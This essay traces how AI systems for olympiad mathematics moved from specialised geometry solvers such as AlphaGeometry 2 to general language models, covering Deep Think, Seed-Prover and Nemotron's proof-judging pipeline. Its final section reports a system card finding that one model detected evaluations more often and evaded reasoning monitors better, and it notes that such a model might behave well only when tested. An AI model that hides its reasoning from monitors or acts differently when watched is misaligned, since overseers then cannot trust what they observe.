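The system as a whole now includes a model that has learned about people and about AI, so anyone judging the system's safety would have to consider that model too. This model, the translator, has limited influence because it can only choose which theorem the solver tries to prove, and a person can compare the short formal statement with the original problem. A general model that reads the problem, finds the proof and writes it up has no such separation between translating and solving.

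### One system for six problems

A geometry solver can win only a limited share of the points at an olympiad. Geometry accounted for 45 of the 150 problems in the 25 contests from 2000 to 2024. A perfect geometry solver would have averaged 12.6 points out of 42, well short of the 29 needed for a gold medal in 2024.

AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry, so Google DeepMind needed AlphaProof for algebra and number theory in 2024, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Google DeepMind was also testing a system built on Gemini that reasoned in ordinary language and didn't need problems translated into a formal language. The company wrote that this system's results on the 2024 problems "showed great promise". Thang Luong led both this work and AlphaGeometry 2. The general approach was already under way when AlphaGeometry 2 had its greatest success, so it can't have been a response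 to a later failure.

A year later, the official entry at the International Mathematical Olympiad was a Gemini model. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, say it explores several possible solutions in parallel and combines them. It solved five problems correctly and earned 35 points.

The developers stress two differences from 2024. That year, experts translated the problems into formal languages and the proofs back into natural language, and the computation took two to three days. Deep Think went from the official problem text to a finished proof within the contest's four-and-a-half-hour limit. Luong called the change a paradigm shift, according to *Gemini Deep Think learns math, wins gold medal at International Math Olympiad* (2025).

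The developers' stated reasons were ordinary language and speed. The complaint about speed applies to AlphaProof but not to geometry, where AlphaGeometry 2 had needed 19 seconds in 2024.

Deep Think was general in that one model handled every subject, but its developers prepared it for the contest. They trained it further on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, gave it access to a collection of good solutions, and added general advice on olympiad problems to its instructions. OpenAI made a stronger claim about its experimental model, which matched Deep Think's score. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports OpenAI's statement that this model was not specific to the olympiad and used only general-purpose techniques.

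### Did the AlphaGeometry team leave specialised solvers behind?

Nine of the 11 people who wrote the AlphaGeometry 2 paper, including Trinh, Chervonyi and Luong, were leads or key contributors on the 2025 entry, and a tenth advised it.

The developers were cautious about giving up symbolic and formal tools. In February 2025, Chervonyi and colleagues wrote that their models' mostly correct proof steps suggested language models might one day manage without a symbolic engine. But they said such tools would "stay essential for math applications" until models became faster and stopped making things up. After Deep Think's gold medal, Luong and Lockhart said that work on AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof was continuing. They expected the most useful systems to combine fluent language with formally verified reasoning.

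Published work since then has mostly used general models. The reference list of *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* includes a February 2026 paper by Trinh, Chervonyi, Luong and others on Aletheia, a research agent that runs on Deep Think and has separate parts for writing, checking and revising proofs. In the same month, *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) described the model's work on research problems in mathematics, physics and computer science, which a program that adds points to figures could not have done.

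None of these statements cites the absence of human text from the first model's training data as a reason for the change. They also don't mention the information a solver has about itself, as either an advantage or a risk.

### Specialised solvers were still faster in 2025

Specialised solvers did extremely well on Problem 2, the only geometry problem at the 2025 olympiad. Superior geometry performance therefore probably doesn't explain why general models replaced AlphaGeometry.

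| System | Translation | Geometry problem | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | By hand | 19 seconds | 28 |
| Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | None | Within 4.5 hours | 35 |
| Seed-Prover with Seed-Geometry, 2025 | By hand | 2 seconds | 30 |
| AlphaGeometry 2, 2025 | By Gemini | 20 seconds | Geometry only |

ByteDance Seed (2025) reported that Seed-Geometry found its proof in two seconds. People had formalized the problems beforehand to ensure the statements were accurate. The rest of the entry ran in Lean and was far slower. Problems 3 and 4 took three days each and produced proofs of 2,000 and 4,000 lines. Geometry was by far the easiest part of the contest for ByteDance, but it could contribute only seven of the 30 points.

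By then, AlphaGeometry 2 could also read the problem with Gemini's help. Google DeepMind had a fast, fully automatic geometry solver but still chose to enter a general model. It seems much more likely that the company wanted one system than that it was dissatisfied with AlphaGeometry.

Deep Think's success on Problem 2 doesn't show that it had caught up on hard geometry either. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems solved by the Google and OpenAI models were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve.

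Some developers concluded that geometry no longer needs special treatment. Axiom (2026), a company whose prover uses Lean for all subjects, put "Geometry Engine Is Not A Must-Have" in a heading about its results on the Putnam, an American university contest. Gavin Zhao (2026), in *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, reports that the prover solved eight of the 12 problems by the end of the contest and the other four in the following days. But the example under Axiom's heading is a single problem whose statement involves the centre of a circle through three points, which is weak evidence about olympiad geometry, where a solver may need to find several unexpected points.

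### Who solved the 2026 geometry problem?

The 2026 olympiad was a better test because its geometry problem, the one about K, L and OM = ON, was hard for people. The median contestant scored one out of seven on it, according to Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026).

Several general systems solved it completely. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 both scored 42 out of 42 under official grading, as did only seven of the 666 human contestants. The investor Deedy Das tried the problems on four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom and Moonshot, and reported full marks for all of them. Another solution is GPT-5.6-Sol's 569-line Lean proof, which a computer has checked.

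Other general models did badly on this problem, so being able to read it was clearly not enough to solve it. In Cline's results, GLM 5.2 earned full marks on three other problems but no points on this one, and a small Qwen model earned two points.

The best-documented solution comes from Nvidia's Nemotron system, which scored 30 points, one more than the gold threshold. It used no formal prover, no outside tools and no internet access. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* describes the procedure:

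1. Three versions of a 550-billion-parameter model write 384 proofs between them, following eight prompts that suggest different strategies.
2. Two of the versions judge each proof eight times. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments call it complete and correct.
3. If no proof passes, the system takes up to 16 of the best, adds the judges' criticisms, and has the three versions write 192 revised proofs.
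4. The revised proofs go through the same check, for up to eight rounds.
5. If several proofs pass, the three versions grade each one from 0 to 7, 16 times each, and the system submits the one with the highest average.

None of the first 384 proofs of the geometry problem passed. A revised proof passed in the second round, after the models had produced 227 million symbols and used 479 hours of GPU time. It took the most computation of the four problems that Nemotron solved.

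In Problem 4 of the same olympiad, two players cut up a paper triangle, and one tries to force an angle of a given size to appear. The problem involves triangles and angles, but AlphaGeometry 2's language cannot describe a game or an unlimited series of cuts. Nemotron solved it in the first round using 43 hours of processor time, about an eleventh of what the classical problem took. Human contestants also found it much easier, with a median score of seven.

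So a general model's advantage was on the problem that a specialised solver couldn't take as input. The general model solved the problem that suits a specialised solver only with a great deal of computation. Chen's proof of that problem uses the kind of step that AlphaGeometry was built to find. After X and Y, he adds E and F, the midpoints of BY and CX, and shows that A, K, L, E and F lie on one circle. Then MA × ME = NA × NF, so M and N are the same distance from the circle's centre. Nobody seems to have published a result for AlphaGeometry 2 on this problem, so we don't know whether it would have solved it in seconds or failed.

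### The price of losing the engine

Nemotron has no symbolic engine, so it has to rely on language models to judge proofs, and they make mistakes. The Nemotron team tested the 16-judgment rule on 300 proofs from a practice set, using a jury of three models from other companies as the standard. The rule accepted about 1% of the proofs the jury judged wrong and rejected 81% of those the jury judged correct.

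The team chose such a strict rule because accepting a wrong proof ends the search, while rejecting a correct one only delays it. One of the 25 accepted proofs deserved no points. It depended on a false claim of symmetry, but it had received full marks in every judgment. At the olympiad, Nemotron's judges estimated a total of about 32 points, two more than the official graders awarded.

AlphaGeometry's engine made an error in its 2020 proof, but a programmer can find a faulty rule and only has to fix it once. A language model's blind spots are harder to locate, and Nemotron's judges and the outside jury had some of the same ones. The move to ordinary language therefore made systems somewhat less reliable but let them handle a wider range of problems, which may be why Luong and Lockhart still wanted formal verification in future systems.

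### General models know what they are

General models also have knowledge that the first AlphaGeometry lacked. Their training data includes text about language models, and developers usually train chatbots to describe themselves as AI. Some can also detect when they are being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's test results and risks. The card reports more signs that the model detected it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

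Recognising tests matters for safety because a model that can do so might behave well only when it detects one. It matters much less in a mathematics contest. Deep Think's instructions included advice on olympiad problems, which made the type of task fairly obvious, and recognising it couldn't make a wrong proof correct.

Nobody seems to have shown that such knowledge helps a model do mathematics. The closest candidate is the ability to criticise and revise one's own work, which was central to Nemotron's success on the geometry problem. But the system sends each proof and its criticisms to all three versions of the model, whichever wrote it. A version can improve a proof without having written it or knowing which version did, so the helpful information is about the proof.

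Nemotron's training supports the same conclusion. The team largely followed DeepSeekMath-V2's earlier reward scheme, which also rewards a model for how well it analyses its own proof, but they set the weight of that part to zero. The resulting model still scored 180 out of 210 on the practice problems, up from 162 before this training. They report no run that kept the self-analysis reward, so it might have helped further.
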